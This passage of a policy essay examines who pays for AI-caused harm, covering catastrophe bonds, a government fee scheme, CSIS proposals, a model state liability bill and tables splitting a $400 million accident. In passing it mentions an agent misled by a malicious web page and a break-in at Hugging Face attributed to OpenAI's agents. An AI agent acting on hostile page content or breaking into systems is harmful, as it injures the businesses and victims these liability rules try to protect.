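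The developer would know far more about the danger than the investors buying catastrophe bonds. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and Trout and colleagues argue that they cannot replace audits and detailed risk assessment. AI Frontiers notes that if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible price, that would itself be a warning. However, it might equally mean that investors could not understand the bond.

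A bond provides money to pay for liability but does not determine who is liable. If the deployer had promised to reimburse the developer, the bond would need to specify whether investors would receive any money recovered from the deployer. An insurer would normally have a right to that money through subrogation, but bondholders are not insurers.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Some AI disasters could cost more than any private arrangement could cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover them and charge developers for it. Developers training models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for every training run.

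The fee would depend on the estimated risk. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee would be the expected damage, $100 million. A developer that halved the chance would save $50 million. The US government also charged nuclear operators for its protection, but it based the charge on a plant's maximum power, so operating more safely did not lower the fee.

A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. Respondents would also predict what others would answer, and they would earn more for choosing answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if respondents expected 10% of the group to choose "one in 10,000" and 25% did, those who chose it would earn more. In theory, people earn the most by answering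 honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to do so too.

Developers would have a reason to lie, because a low estimate means a low fee. Trout would fill most of the survey with independent experts and could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. But the answer would still affect competitors' fees, so the developer might exaggerate the danger instead. The survey also rewards experts for agreeing with each other, and they could all be honest and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Respondents would not lose money for underestimating the risk, as an insurer that set its premiums too low eventually would.

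Trout would use some of the fees to match what developers spend on safety research. The matching is meant to support research that benefits everyone but that nobody wants to pay for. The formula favours projects that several developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

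Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents related to an uninsurable risk, so that a developer pays for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Trout objects that this could violate the constitutional right to due process, that juries would have to guess how closely two risks were related, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. One advantage of Weil's approach is that a developer would find it harder to make one of its deployers pay, because some courts refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse punitive damages.

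### Measures to build an insurance market

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written by Gregory Allen for the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a more gradual approach of leaving liability mostly where it is and trying to make more of it insurable.

Its first recommendation is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report minor incidents anonymously, as pilots do, but would have to report severe ones in fields such as health care. It also recommends that state and federal officials decide how broad AI exclusions should be and set a date by which insurers must declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. A deployer would then know before an accident whether its policy covered its promise to the developer.

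The third proposal is a federal guarantee for catastrophes, which Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages. Private insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, and then the government, much as in the American scheme for nuclear accidents. CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear scheme fits AI imperfectly, because a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Congress would have to decide in advance which failures qualify and who certifies them.

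The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that any of these proposals are necessary. They argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that better information would help that market develop faster, and that a government guarantee would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey were right. But even an unused guarantee could encourage developers to take more risks if they expected the government to pay for a catastrophe.

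The fourth recommendation is to license independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut has authorised a trial of up to five such organisations from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks once chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. CSIS answers that checkers would need a public licence, and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed checker.

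The legal protection for passing the check could matter more than the check itself. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that a company that passed was not liable for the kind of harm the check covered. A victim could defeat the presumption only with strong evidence that the company had committed deliberate misconduct, misled the checker or hidden risks found later. If a developer and a deployer were both merely careless but only the developer had passed, the victim would probably recover only from the deployer, and a deployer with few assets could not pay a large claim.

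Trout and colleagues focus on insurers. They believe that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers pooled their data, agreed on policy wording and tested systems before covering them. They also want developers to give insurers records of how deployers use the models, such as which tools an agent calls and whether anyone has switched off a safety filter. These records would help insurers charge careful and careless deployers different prices. The report has contributors from insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, not all of whom endorse every claim.

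But they also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure in the developer's model, which would protect an insurer from thousands of simultaneous claims. Unless developers changed their standard terms, a deployer that took every reasonable precaution could then have to pay a victim without being able to recover the money from anyone.

### A ban on promises to reimburse developers

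The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer of a product. If the model is defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped to cause the harm is jointly and severally liable. A company that has paid can then claim contribution from the others. The court divides the cost according to how much each company contributed to the defect and the harm, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the accident.

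The bill voids any promise to reimburse the developer for liability under the act, but not a developer's promise to reimburse a deployer. Under Colorado's law, neither company can make the other pay for its own violation, but the law applies only to discrimination.

In a $100 million accident that was 70% the developer's fault, voiding the deployer's promise to reimburse the developer in full would lower the cost to the deployer and its insurer from $100 million to $30 million. A ban would again change nothing in the $400 million accident.

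Another section voids terms that waive or limit claims under the act. A deployer could argue that these claims include its own claim for contribution. If a court agreed, a cap of 12 months' fees would no longer protect the developer. But the wording is unclear, and a court might decide that the section protects only victims.

A ban this broad would also block sensible bargains like the earlier one between a large bank and a start-up. The Future of Life Institute justifies the ban by arguing that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results, while deployers have limited ability to test a model. This argument fits a small clinic better than a large bank. The bill takes some account of who controls the model by moving the manufacturer's liability to anyone whose substantial and unforeseeable alteration of the model caused the harm. The developer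 has to prove that this happened, and ordinary fine-tuning does not count as such an alteration.

### An illustrative rule: the insurer pays first

British law makes a self-driving vehicle's insurer pay a victim before anyone has settled the cause. None of these plans would require the same of an AI deployer's insurer. The following example, which none of these authors has proposed, illustrates how an equivalent rule for AI might work.

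Under one proposal, every business that deploys a frontier model would need $50 million of liability insurance, and the policy could not exclude harm caused by AI. If the system injured someone, the insurer would pay up to $50 million without waiting for proof of fault. Ordinary liability law would apply to any damages above that amount. The insurer could then recover its payment depending on what caused the injury.

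| Cause of the accident | Who repays the insurer |
|---|---|
| A fault in the model | The developer |
| A mistake by the deployer | Nobody |
| The deployer knowingly ignored the developer's safety instructions | The deployer |

If the companies share the blame, a court divides the loss, and the insurer's payment counts towards the deployer's share first. A reimbursement clause cannot change who repays the insurer. Otherwise, a developer could repay the insurer and then use the clause to demand the money from the deployer, which would undo the result of the test.

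To find the cause of an accident, an investigator could run the same inputs through the developer's model without the deployer's software and settings. If the model repeated the mistake, the fault would probably lie in the model. Trout and colleagues suggest this method for deciding whether an exclusion applies, and it would work equally well for deciding who repays the insurer.

An investigation won't always give a clear answer. An AI model can respond differently to the same input, and a malicious web page that misled an agent may have disappeared by the time anyone investigates. The developer might also hold the best evidence. The model bill partly addresses these problems by requiring developers to keep test results and records of a model's behaviour for six years. If they cannot produce them, a court may infer that the missing records would have counted against them. Some disputes would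 still take years, but a victim owed less than $50 million would already have been paid.

### Three ways to handle a $400 million accident

The earlier $400 million accident shows how the main approaches differ. As before, the solvent developer is 70% at fault and has a $200 million policy, while the deployer has $60 million in assets and a $50 million policy. In this example, the deployer made a mistake but did not knowingly ignore any instructions.

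Free contracting means that there is no special statute and both companies are jointly and severally liable. Where the developer alone is liable, we assume at first that it cannot recover anything from the deployer. The final cost, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

| Rule | Deployer itself | Deployer's insurer | Developer's insurer | Developer itself | Uninsured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
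| Free contracting, no reimbursement clause | 60 | 50 | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| The same, but the deployer's policy excludes AI | 60 | 0 | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Deployer's insurer pays first | 60 | 50 | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| Developer alone liable, with its $200 million policy | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Developer alone liable, with a $2 billion policy | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The victim receives the full $400 million in every case, because the developer can pay. Making the deployer's insurer pay first produces the same final split as free contracting without a reimbursement clause, but the victim gets the first $50 million sooner and the insurer cannot use an AI exclusion to avoid paying it. Blocking the exclusion protects the developer as much as the victim, since the exclusion would have cost the developer $50 million.

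Under free contracting, the developer can also promise to reimburse the deployer in full, in which case each company and its insurer end up paying the same as under exclusive developer liability (fourth row). Conversely, if the law made the developer alone liable but let it claim 30% from the deployer, the costs would be those in the first row.

The results for victims change if the developer has no money beyond its insurance. With a $200 million policy, the victim would receive $310 million under free contracting, or $260 million if the deployer's policy excluded AI. The insurer-pays-first rule would again provide $310 million. Exclusive developer liability would provide only $200 million, because the victim could not claim against the deployer's assets or insurance. With a $2 billion policy, the victim would be compensated in full. Exclusive liability can be the best or the worst of the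 three for victims, depending on whether the developer has the larger policy.

A precaution that lowers the chance of this accident by one percentage point saves $4 million on average. Under free contracting without a clause, or if the insurer pays first, the deployer would gain $600,000 of that, its insurer $500,000, the developer $900,000 and the developer's insurer $2 million. If the precaution cost $1 million, neither the deployer nor the developer would pay for it alone. The developer would still gain from contributing $400,000, the part of the cost that exceeds the deployer's gain, provided that it could check that the deployer had taken the precaution.

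If the developer alone is liable and has its $200 million policy, it and its insurer gain $2 million each, so the developer has a stronger reason to fix faults in the model. The deployer gains nothing from being careful unless its contract makes it pay for carelessness. With a $2 billion policy, the developer's own money is also safe, so its reason to be careful depends almost entirely on how well its insurer inspects it and adjusts the premium. This is why Trout cares so much about what kind of insurer provides the cover.

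The insurer-pays-first rule works best for smaller accidents. A victim who lost $30 million would receive all of it from the deployer's insurer, but after a $50 billion accident the guaranteed $50 million would be only 0.1% of the damage. The rule also does nothing when there is no deployer, as in the Hugging Face break-in. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what its agents had done and for $100 million of computing power to strengthen defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. Exclusive developer liability would at least make clear whom to sue, although Trout's version covers only catastrophes.

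A legislature could combine the two rules, with the deployer's insurer paying first in ordinary accidents and the developer alone liable for catastrophes. Suppose the dividing line were $500 million and the developer could recover nothing from the deployer above it. The deployer would lose its entire $60 million in a $499 million accident and nothing in a $501 million one, so it would have an incentive to argue that the damage exceeded $500 million. Letting the developer recover the deployer's share in both cases would remove that incentive and leave the deployer with something to lose in the largest accidents.
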